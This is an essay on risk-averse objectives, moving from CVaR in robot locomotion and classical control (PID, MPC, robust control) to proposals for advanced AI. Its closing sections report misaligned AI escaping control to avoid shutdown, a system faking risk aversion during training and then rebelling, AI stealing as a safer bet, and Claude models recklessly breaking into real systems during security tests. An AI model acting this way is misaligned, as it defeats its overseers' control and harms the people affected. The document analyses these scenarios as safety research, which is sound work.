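Hardware tests give some support for adding a risk measure. The ramp test described earlier was part of a larger comparison on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. That comparison also included a more cautious policy and a third surface.

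| Policy | Success on flat ground | Success on a ramp | Success on turf hiding soft cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Conventional | 100% | 30% | 55% |

Each setting had 15 trials, so 70% would be 10.5 successes, and the figures are presumably rounded. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 70% versus 30% would occur by chance about 3% to 14% of the time, depending on the rounding. The most cautious policy was the slowest and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials. The conventional policy walked fastest on flat ground.

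On a simulated 20-degree slope, the conventional policy earned the highest return, but on the real ramp, where it met unexpected contacts, it earned less reward per second than the α = 0.25 policy and fell more often. The conventional policy was also a weak baseline, because all three policies had trained only on flat ground, with small variations in joint settings and sensor noise. Commercial developers usually train on much more varied terrain.

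The researchers also had the robot try the three policies and keep the one that earned the most reward. On turf, this method consistently rejected the α = 0.05 policy, which had stayed upright most often. The reward favoured speed, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can overlook safer policies that earn less.

Schneider and colleagues compared risk settings after more thorough training, with seven kinds of terrain, a learned motor model and domain randomisation. On the 27-centimetre step, where the bold setting had beaten the cautious one, the risk-neutral setting did worst. It failed in 75% of attempts and succeeded in 12.5%, but had only two more failures than the cautious setting. The policy used the Wang metric, which reweights the whole distribution of returns. In simulation, a version trained with CVaR did worst of those tested, perhaps because CVaR ignores the higher returns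 and makes training less stable.

### Does randomisation make CVaR unnecessary?

In a simple case, randomisation can replace CVaR completely. Suppose the designer of the two-route robot expects ice to cause a crash on one trip in 1,000. If the designer makes ice 20 times as common in the simulator, the short route's mean return there is 7.8, the same as its CVaR at α = 0.05 with the expected amount of ice. Designers who choose wide ranges often make extreme conditions more common in training than they expect in service, so their policies can become cautious without a risk measure. The drawback is also similar to that of a risk measure. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes policies trained on wide ranges as robust but inefficient.

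Training on a fixed range of conditions differs from training with CVaR when the designer doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. A fixed range gives a condition the same weight whether or not the policy can already handle it, while CVaR gives more weight to the conditions that currently cause the worst returns. This probably explains why CVaR improved the 10th percentile of returns so much in *EPOpt*, where the policies with and without CVaR trained on the same range of robots.

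*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* also compares the two in simulation. When carrying a rolling ball on flat ground, the robot stayed up for an average of 96% of the episode with the CVaR policy, 54% with a conventional policy, and 23% with a conventional policy trained with wider randomisation. When it walked off a 40-centimetre platform, it landed successfully 93% of the time with the CVaR policy and 21% with the widely randomised one. The advantage was smaller at 45 centimetres, where the rates were 31% and 14%. The researchers also tested the CVaR policy on a real robot but reported no success rates for those tests.

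These results suggest that CVaR can improve on randomisation alone. But wider randomisation ranges sometimes made the policy worse than the ordinary baseline, so better-chosen ranges might have narrowed the gap. A developer whose robot keeps falling on ice would do better to add ice to the simulator before trying a risk measure, because CVaR can only give extra weight to conditions the simulator includes.

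## What does conventional control already provide?

Most machines that an RL policy could run already have a controller, often one that engineers have refined for decades. These controllers can enforce limits, and some apply risk measures, without learning. A new method has to improve on them by enough to justify replacing them.

### PID and model predictive control

The most common kind is the PID controller, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It measures the error e, the gap between the desired value of a quantity and its actual value, and sets its output to

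u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt.

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to accumulated past error and the third to how fast the error is changing, so an engineer has only three numbers to tune. *Control in the Process Industries* (Craig, Aldrich and colleagues, 2011) explains that PID controllers work reasonably well in most applications, generally need no model of the process and come with established tuning rules. Airliners' flight controls still use them, with gains that change with flight conditions. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) attributes this at least partly to certification.

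A basic PID controller doesn't plan ahead. Model predictive control (MPC) does, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 at every step k.

Here f is a model of the system, c is the cost of each step, V estimates the total cost after the last planned step, and g contains the limits. The controller applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

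Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm and the water stands at 95 cm. Inflow raises the level by 3 cm a minute, but a forecast predicts a surge of 9 cm a minute in the third and fourth minutes. The pump can remove at most 5 cm a minute. A PID controller set to hold 95 cm removes 3 cm a minute until the surge arrives. The level then rises by 4 cm a minute even with the pump at full power, and would reach 103 cm. An MPC controller that predicts the level four minutes ahead detects the overflow and runs the pump at full power from the start. This lowers the level to 91 cm before the surge, so it peaks at 99 cm. A controller that predicted only two minutes ahead would detect the overflow too late to prevent it.

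*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee depends on the model. If the pump is worn and removes only 4 cm a minute, the level reaches 103 cm despite the plan.

Engineers can still see what such a controller is doing and change it. If the permitted level changes, they edit one number, whereas they might have to retrain a learned policy. An operator who wonders why the pump is running can look at the predicted surge. If performance drifts, staff can compare the model's predictions with measurements and correct the part of the model that is wrong.

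Samad and colleagues describe a Honeywell system for plants that make ethylene, the raw material of many plastics. It coordinates 15 to 30 MPC controllers, each of which replans every 30 to 60 seconds. Installation takes 9 to 12 months. After that, a plant needs half of one engineer's time or a quarterly visit from Honeywell, and it typically gains production worth $1.5 million to $3 million a year. General Motors also uses MPC, in mass-produced turbocharged engines.

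In a chemical plant, MPC usually sets targets for PID loops rather than replacing them. Skogestad (2023) disputes the view that MPC can solve every control problem and defends the simple elements that industry combines with PID. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which had more than 200,000 users by 2020, also combines a PID algorithm with other methods, including a model of the patient's insulin and limits on the dose. An RL developer would therefore compete with a layered system whose parts the staff already understand.

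### The 2018 survey

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members how much impact various control methods had had in practice. *IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad, 2018) lists the members as 36 people from industry, 37 from universities, two from government and two retired. Of the 66 who replied, 34 had experience in process control, 14 in aerospace and 10 in the car industry, with some overlap.

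| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| MPC | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

Robust control designs a controller to work for every system within a stated range of modelling errors. It is decades old and has a thorough mathematical theory, but only about a quarter of the respondents thought it had made a large difference. The share was 36% among those with aerospace experience and 9% among those from the process industries. IFAC (2019) called robust, nonlinear and adaptive control "crown jewels of control theory" and described their ratings as regrettable.

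The survey collected opinions rather than counting installations. Samad and colleagues suspect that many respondents didn't know where companies use advanced methods. Their example is Seagate, which had shipped billions of disk-drive suspensions with robust controllers since 2007. Its list of methods had no separate entry for RL or risk-sensitive control, and the answers predate the driverless taxis and the distillation column that RL now helps run. A later survey by the committee asked about companies' priorities instead of the impact of each method.

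Even so, the ratings weaken the argument that slow adoption shows risk-averse RL is unsound, because robust control is well founded and has also spread slowly. But slow adoption isn't evidence that a method is sound, since industry also ignores bad ideas.

Engineers sometimes overcome their resistance to robust control when traditional methods fall short. They used it on Rosetta, the European spacecraft that reached a comet in 2014, because traditional methods couldn't point and turn the craft well enough with its large, flexible solar panels. When some of the electronics had deteriorated after ten years in space, they added a retuned robust controller through a software update.

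### Risk aversion before deep learning

Risk-averse control has a similar history. In 1973, a year after Howard and Matheson's paper, Jacobson applied an exponential criterion to machines with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. For a cost C, where lower is better, the controller minimises

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

which is the entropic risk measure with the signs reversed. Larger values of θ are more cautious.

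A one-step example shows the effect. A drone is x metres off course, the controller moves it by u, and a gust adds a random displacement w with a standard deviation of one metre. The cost is u² + (x + u + w)². The controller with the lowest average cost corrects half of the error, however strong the gusts are. Jacobson's criterion reduces, apart from a constant, to minimising

u² + (x + u)² / (1 − 2θ).

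At θ = 0.25, the remaining error counts twice as much, and the controller corrects two-thirds of it. At θ = 0.4, the error counts five times as much, and the controller corrects five-sixths of it. From θ = 0.5 upward, the criterion is infinite whatever the controller does. This is called the "neurotic breakdown" of excessive caution, and stronger gusts make it happen at a lower θ. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) shows that, in general, the best action below the breakdown point is a linear function of the state, so the controller is nearly as simple to run as an ordinary one.

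Whittle extended the theory in the 1980s to controllers that receive only noisy measurements, and published a book on it in 1990. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) cites his work alongside studies of homing missiles and active car suspensions. Research continues, and *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) builds on both Jacobson and Whittle.

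The theory is also closely linked to robust control. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) proves that Jacobson's problem is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the disturbances but incurs a penalty for their size. In the drone example, the penalty for a gust of w is w²/(2θ). The penalty shrinks as θ rises, and beyond 0.5 the adversary can do unlimited damage. H-infinity control, the kind of robust control used on Rosetta, limits how far any disturbance can be amplified. Its best controller lies at the breakdown point, where the penalty is as small as it can be without the damage becoming unlimited. Raising θ from zero thus moves a design from ordinary average-cost control towards H-infinity control. However, Jacobson's criterion still needs a probability model of the noise, which H-infinity control doesn't.

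Wang and Chapman sort the field into three overlapping paradigms: worst-case, risk-neutral and risk-averse. They credit the worst-case paradigm with "tremendous success" in aerospace. It suits problems where engineers know the bounds on disturbances, those bounds don't shift unexpectedly, and the resulting controller isn't too cautious to be useful. H-infinity control belongs to this paradigm, so engineers have long flown controllers that are more cautious than those that minimize average cost, and they designed that caution in using a model, without trial and error.

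### CVaR without reinforcement learning

MPC can use any of the three paradigms. Suppose the tank's surge is 9 cm a minute with probability 98% and 11 cm a minute with probability 2%. With the pump at full power, the level rises by 8 cm or 12 cm during the surge. The planner has to compute how low the water must be before the surge.

| Rule for the level after the surge | Highest level allowed before it | Overflow in the larger surge |
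|---|---|---|
| Probability of overflow at most 5% | 92 cm | 4 cm |
| Average at most 100 cm | 91.9 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 100 cm | 90.4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No overflow in either case | 88 cm | None |

The first rule is a chance constraint, and the third is a CVaR constraint. The CVaR rule reduces the overflow but doesn't prevent it. It also requires the planner to start pumping earlier, since two minutes at full power lower the water only to 91 cm.

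The most ambitious field trials of this idea used STEP, a navigation system for robots on rough ground. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) tested an early version in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) then ran a fuller version in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring tunnels, urban spaces and caves. They used a wheeled robot and Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

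STEP divides the ground into cells and estimates the danger of each from laser scans. The dangers include collisions, high steps, tipping, slipping and hidden drops. Each estimate has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows where sensing is poor. Dixit and colleagues assume that the combined danger follows a normal distribution, so its CVaR has a simple formula. The CVaR is μ + 2.06σ at α = 0.05 and about μ + 0.2σ at α = 0.9.

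A poorly seen patch might have μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, and a well-seen slope μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.02. At α = 0.9 the patch scores 0.24 and the slope 0.40, so the robot chooses the patch. At α = 0.05 the scores are 0.61 and 0.44, so it chooses the slope. As the robot approaches and sees the patch better, its σ shrinks, and the robot may switch back to the patch.

One planner then searches for a long-range route with low total risk. A second uses MPC to follow that route over a short distance, while respecting limits on speed, tilt and risk. If the second planner finds no acceptable plan, STEP relaxes the risk level, and if every path leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can. The mapping and planning typically needed about one processor core. Wang and Chapman's CVaR calculation for a stormwater system was far slower, but it solved for the best policy from every state and didn't assume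 normal distributions.

That assumption is also STEP's main weakness. STEP avoids the shortage of tail data by assuming the tail's shape in advance, so CVaR only adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. A hidden drop doesn't follow a normal distribution, because it is either there or not. The evidence that STEP helps is also limited. In 50 simulated runs, cautious settings produced longer and statistically safer routes. For the competition, Dixit and colleagues describe successful passages through difficult sections but don't compare them with a risk-neutral planner. STEP does show that a robot can use CVaR in real time, outside a laboratory and without RL.

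### Costs, staff and old equipment

Companies weigh more than technical merit. In the IFAC committee's later survey, respondents ranked twelve reasons for improving their next generation of products. Cost reduction was among the top three in seven of eight sectors and came first in aerospace, energy and the process industries, though some sectors had very few respondents (aerospace had five). Samad and colleagues add that control researchers rarely discuss cost as an objective.

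Old equipment makes changes more expensive. Aircraft and chemical plants operate for decades, and the processors inside machines are often several generations behind those in desktop computers. A plant's engineers can adjust a controller on site after installing it, but a carmaker that finds a fault in a controller may have to recall every car that uses it, so it has to validate the design far more thoroughly before the first sale.

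The choice of control method also depends on staff. One member of the IFAC committee asked for advanced control that people could use without being experts in mathematics. Craig and colleagues worry that as university research on process control shrinks, plants will lose the people who would argue for better methods. They also note that a few well-publicised successes can make a method standard, as happened in the cement industry.

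Liability probably also favours familiar methods, because a manufacturer may find it easier to defend standard practice after an accident. This is a plausible guess, but none of these surveys measured the effect.

Engineers have overcome these barriers when the benefit was large and visible, as in the ethylene plants and on Rosetta. The barriers help explain why RL of any kind is rare, but they explain much less about why developers who already use RL leave out a risk measure. A measure applied only during training needs no new sensors or processors in the finished machine, but it takes extra engineering time and its benefit is hard to demonstrate. The operator of an ethylene plant can see an extra $1.5 million in its accounts within a year, whereas a company can't observe the one-in-a-million accident it prevented.

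### Where conventional control falls short

Reiter and colleagues observe that engineers use MPC where data are scarce and a convenient model exists, and that RL has succeeded where developers can generate plenty of data. Walking over rough ground is a problem of the second kind. The equations of motion change abruptly each time a foot lands or lifts. A four-legged robot has 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground at any moment, and about a trillion possible sequences over ten moments. An MPC planner has to simplify this problem to solve it in time. With RL, the search happens during training, and afterwards the robot only has to evaluate a network.

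City driving is difficult for another reason: nobody has a reliable equation for what a pedestrian will do next. Operators at the chemical plant had been adjusting the distillation column's valves by hand because standard methods couldn't control the column.

In such tasks, RL first had to do something that older methods did badly or not at all, and average return is a good objective at that stage. If a robot falls on half of its walks, preventing falls improves both the mean and the CVaR. The two objectives lead to different behavior mainly once failures are rare and the robot must slow down to avoid the last few. Training on CVaR from the start can be harmful, as Greenberg and colleagues' maze experiment showed, because the updates may leave out the successful runs.

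Developers could also keep the limits separate from the objective, as MPC does, by adding a safety filter to a risk-neutral policy.

STEP suggests one more reason why walking controllers in particular have stayed risk-neutral. It used CVaR to choose where Spot should walk and left the leg movements to Boston Dynamics' own gaits. A planner can often choose between a short, doubtful route and a long, safe one, but a leg controller halfway up a step seldom has such a choice. A robot can therefore be cautious overall even if the policy that moves its legs maximises average return.

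## Should advanced AI rely on risk-averse objectives?

Engineers can list most of the ways a water tank or a walking robot might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that writes software, handles money and operates other programs. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for ways to make such systems cautious without naming every harm in advance. Some of their proposals apply a risk measure to the reward. Others build caution into how the system chooses plans, what it believes about the world, or how strongly it pursues money and computing power.

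### Exploring, imitating and expecting the worst

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses risk-sensitive criteria as a way to make exploration safer. An RL agent that tries unfamiliar actions may do irreversible damage. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues suggested optimising the worst case, limiting the probability of very bad performance or penalising variance. They noted that researchers hadn't yet tested these criteria with deep neural networks.

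All of these criteria depend on the reward, which may leave out something important. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, addresses that problem. It starts with a base distribution of plans that are fairly safe on average, such as those a person might make, and a utility function that scores them. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution instead of choosing the plan with the highest score.

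MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, mentions a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one human-like trading plan in 10,000 would crash the market, and that this plan also earns the most money. A maximiser chooses it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses it once in 1,000 decisions, because drawing only from the top tenth of plans makes each of them ten times as likely as before. In general,

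P(the quantilizer picks plan a) ≤ γ(a)/q,

where γ(a) is the plan's probability in the base distribution. If costs are never negative, the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution, however wrong the utility function is.

The same limit applies to the adversary in the dual form of CVaR, with α in place of q. So the quantilizer's average result, measured by whatever standard people actually care about, is at least the CVaR of the base distribution at level q.

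This protection weakens over a series of decisions. Ten choices at q = 0.1 can make a dangerous sequence up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer who keeps lowering q may see performance improve until the system suddenly fails. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own caution when it modifies itself or builds new agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that the method would reduce performance too much because it limits planning on every task, dangerous or not.

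A simple approximation is still easy to run. A developer can have a language model write N answers and keep the one with the best score, which makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as if the model wrote only one.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that is cautious about what it does not know. The agent considers many models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then finds the lowest mean return each policy has in any of the selected models, and picks the policy whose lowest mean return is highest.

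Suppose the two-route robot assigns a 90% probability to a crash rate of 0.001, 9% to a rate of 0.02 and 1% to a rate of 0.1. The short route's mean return in these three cases is 9.89, 7.8 and −1. If the chosen level is 95%, the robot ignores the third case and takes the short route, but at 99.5% it includes that case and takes the long route.

The agent can also hand decisions to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if nobody told it which events to avoid. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. These proofs assume that the agent's set of models includes a correct one, and they concern an idealised agent that no computer could run.

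### Paying an AI not to rebel

A more recent proposal concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to escape human control to avoid being shut down or modified. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems so that each extra unit of resources, such as money or computing power, matters less to them than the last. People could then afford to pay a misaligned system to cooperate.

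The recommended utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw),

where a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Maximising its expected value is equivalent to maximising the entropic risk measure of wealth with β = −a. At a = 0.01 per dollar, a coin toss for $100 is worth about $38 to the system.

Suppose the system believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability r and bring it almost unlimited wealth. It also believes that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars with probability s. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most r, while cooperating is worth s(1 − exp(−ax)). Cooperating is better when

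x > (1/a) ln(s/(s − r)).

With a = 0.01, r = 0.5 and s = 0.51, the price is about $394. Forethought calculates that this amounts to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the system trusted people more, with s = 0.9, the price would fall to $81. A risk-neutral system with the same chance of success would require more than half the universe.

No payment is enough if s is no greater than r. Forethought accepts that the scheme would fail with an AI system that was nearly certain of winning. It recommends making deals with less powerful systems first, for instance by paying them to reveal their real goals or to do safety research.

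The coefficient doesn't have to be exact. At a = 0.000001, the price rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for very capable work. But too much caution can lead a system to steal when stealing is the safer bet. If it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, it will steal once a exceeds about 0.07.

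Risk aversion of this kind could also interact badly with a system's other goals. Forethought warns against combining it with the sole aim of maximising human welfare, because such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. It considers risk aversion much safer in a system that aims to follow instructions and respect rules.

Most risk-sensitive RL, such as CVaR training, is meant to reduce accidents caused by a system that pursues the right reward. The proposal would instead make the system risk-averse about resources as a precaution in case it has the wrong goals, and this risk aversion may do nothing to prevent accidents.

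### Fine-tuning for the worst answers

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models, which developers commonly fine-tune by RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. RL then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores on average. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original model, whose role is therefore similar to that of a quantilizer's base distribution.

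*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces average reward with a version of CVaR as the training objective. The program generates a batch of answers and ranks them by reward. Following Greenberg and colleagues, it first updates the model using the whole batch, then gradually narrows to only the worst answers. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or continue possibly offensive comments without toxic language. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

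| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 scores are averages over three training runs, while the GPT-J scores come from one. Results for the film reviews varied a lot between runs, so the toxicity results are stronger evidence. The risk-averse GPT-2 also became slightly worse at predicting well-written positive reviews. Both models are very small by current standards, and the tail was wide, with α ranging from 0.2 to 0.4 in a comparison of settings.

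Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that any one risk level suits every application and user, so they trained a single model that takes the level, α, as an input. They used five levels between 0.1 and 0.9 in training and tested the model on levels in between. On a harmfulness test at α = 0.2, their main model, with 70 million parameters, scored 8.54. A model trained only for that level scored 8.58, while one trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57. An untrained model that was told how cautious to be scored 0.98.

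The two methods define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues use the worst answers in the whole batch, so difficult prompts get more weight. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over the prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 leads to dangerous answers, that prompt gets a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, however small α is. A developer who wanted to prevent rare disasters would have to consider how the tail is defined as well as the value of α.

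### Why some developers want more risk

Some researchers have made language models risk-seeking in mathematical reasoning. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that a trained language model already strongly favours certain solutions, and that ordinary RL mostly reinforces them. They maximise the entropic risk measure with a positive β, which gives extra weight to high rewards.

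Suppose a model attempts each problem 16 times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a hard problem that it solves only once, ordinary RL gives the correct answer a weight of 0.94 in the update, while risk-sensitive RL with β = 2 gives it a weight of 2.14. On an easy problem that it fails only once, the weight on the wrong answer shrinks from −0.94 to −0.43. The model therefore learns more from a rare success and less from a rare failure than it would under ordinary RL.

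When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on one collection of problems, this raised its average accuracy on six tests from 26.6% to 28.6%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. But the new model was less reliable on easy problems. It sometimes failed on 3% of the problems that the ordinary model always solved, while the ordinary model sometimes failed on only 1% of the problems that the new one always solved.

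*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) takes a related approach, rewarding a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. This also improved exploration without reducing accuracy on single attempts.

Risk-seeking suits mathematics because a wrong attempt does no harm and a checker can discard it. It would be a poor objective for an agent working on a company's live systems, where a rare failure may matter more than any number of successes. These experiments also show that developers are willing to change the objective when the benefit appears in a test score, but the benefit of preventing rare disasters seldom appears in one.

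### Does caution survive higher stakes?

Developers can train an AI system on small gambles but can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests a harmless version of this problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical ones with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safer option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted its internal activity directly.

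That is a large change from a small amount of training, but the best versions still chose the risky option about a third of the time. If a system had ten opportunities to rebel and an independent 30% chance of doing so each time, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once. The gambles were also imaginary, so the results may not predict what a model would do with real money or power.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead of giving examples of correct choices. Thornley, who co-wrote the original proposal, also co-wrote this paper. The team wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also specified a = 0.01. They put it in the instructions of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the constitution,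 to imitate the first on 960 open-ended situations. They repeated this with 12 versions of the constitution on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

The next test presented the decisions in different forms. Some questions placed the decision within a longer task, required the model to act through a software tool, or replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely". On the two Qwen models, the best of the 12 versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked gambles. These figures overstate the method's performance because they come from the best of 12 versions. On the Gemma models, training on gambles did as well as this method or better.

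The largest Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable bet in a test. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards in a questionnaire. This side effect would matter if people wanted to pay AI systems a wage. A system that discounted the future at 10% a day, instead of 10% a year, would have to be paid about $39 a day for the deal that Forethought prices at 10 cents.

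### The argument from engineering

Engineers rarely trust risk-averse objectives where failure has serious consequences, and their reasons also apply to advanced AI. This suggests that developers should not make a risk-averse objective a main safeguard for advanced AI.

The first premise is doubtful as stated, because there is no public record of engineers deploying risk-averse RL and then rejecting it, and they have long trusted robust control, which is also cautious. The rarity of risk-averse RL is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the argument depends on whether the specific reasons for that rarity also apply to advanced AI.

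The difficulty of estimating the tail carries over to advanced AI and becomes worse. For the two-route robot, the tail consists of crashes, which are easy to recognise. For a language model, it consists of answers that receive low scores from the reward model. Suppose one style of answer scores 10 on 95% of questions and 0 on the rest. Another always scores 8, but one answer in 1,000 contains dangerous advice that the reward model fails to detect. The first style has the better mean, 9.5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0, compared with 8 for the second. Training with a risk-averse objective would therefore select the second style and make the model more dangerous.

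The film-review experiment gives a milder example, because its reward model measured how positive the text was, not whether it made sense. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continued that it "was fantastic" and scored 0.69, while the ordinary model gave a rambling answer and scored −1.50. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect proxies for human judgement. A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest score, an approach similar to that of Cohen and Hutter's agent, but this helps only if at least one reward model gives the harmful output a low score.

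Rare failures also happen more often when a system has many users. If an assistant answers 100 million questions a day, an answer that occurs once in a million questions will appear about 100 times a day. The language-model experiments used values of α of 0.1 and above, so they provide little evidence about failures this rare.

Choosing a risk level is also harder for advanced AI. The designers of ACAS X could define a near mid-air collision in feet and compare their system with its predecessor. AI developers have no agreed scale on which to compare an insult, a leaked password and help with an attack. As with the two-route robot, how often a given α permits disasters depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain. If one developer thinks a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a success is good, and another thinks it is a billion times as bad, the same α permits disasters a million times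 as often under the first developer's rewards.

Risk aversion about resources largely avoids both difficulties. Trainers can calculate the right answer to a gamble with known odds, so they don't need a learned reward model. In the examples above, any coefficient between 0.000001 and about 0.07 would make cooperation affordable without encouraging theft. This range is far wider than the one an engineer has when setting α for a safety limit.

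Every version still faces the gap between training and the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the environment was real. It found no attempt at concealment.

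A cautious objective might have helped, but only if the models had assigned a non-negligible probability to the target being real. Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance that a target is real and that an attack would then do serious harm. CVaR at α = 0.05 treats that chance as 40%. If the model has instead lowered its estimate to one in a million, CVaR treats it as one in 50,000, and the attack still looks harmless. The assessment is therefore evidence that a safeguard must either also act on a system's beliefs or not depend on them.

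### What general-purpose systems lack

Other reasons for the engineers' choice don't apply to advanced AI. The developer of a general-purpose AI model faces nothing like aircraft certification, so it can change the training objective without redoing years of approval work. That makes risk-averse objectives easier to try, but it also means there are no independent checks to show whether they work.

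Engineers could often leave out a risk measure because a safety filter or conventional controller already enforced the important limits. A general-purpose system usually has no safe set that anyone can specify and no fallback that is always harmless. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. Developers can restrict a system's access, monitor its actions and require human approval for some of them, but none of these measures covers every harm the way the braking filter covers a collision ahead.

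The best argument for a cautious objective is that CVaR helps most when bad outcomes vary widely and designers can't list them in advance. That is truer of general-purpose AI than of a distillation column. If filters are also weaker for such systems, extra caution inside the system is more useful, even if it is unreliable.

How much safety a risk-averse objective adds depends on whether it fails together with the other safeguards. A braking filter still works if the policy behind it is badly trained, but a risk-averse objective is part of the training, so whatever makes the training go wrong may also remove the caution. Forethought acknowledges that a misaligned system that wanted vast resources could pretend to be risk-averse throughout its training and rebel afterwards. It argues that risk aversion is still an easier target than good values, because the system can end up with any goal that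 a small but likely payment would satisfy. That argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a system that was trying to deceive its trainers.

In ordinary alignment training, the effects of some methods carry over to new situations better than others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with quite different, fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Dhoot and colleagues likewise found that statements about the model's character worked better than rules for particular situations. For caution to carry over to situations that developers can't rehearse, teaching a model why and when to be careful therefore looks more promising than penalising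 the worst 5% of its answers.

A developer could reasonably add either kind of training to a system that also has outside limits on what it can do. Relying on such training as the main protection would be a mistake at present, because a model that takes the reckless option in a third of hypothetical cases needs other safeguards when it faces real ones. Measured failure rates like this are a better reason for that judgement than engineers' habits.
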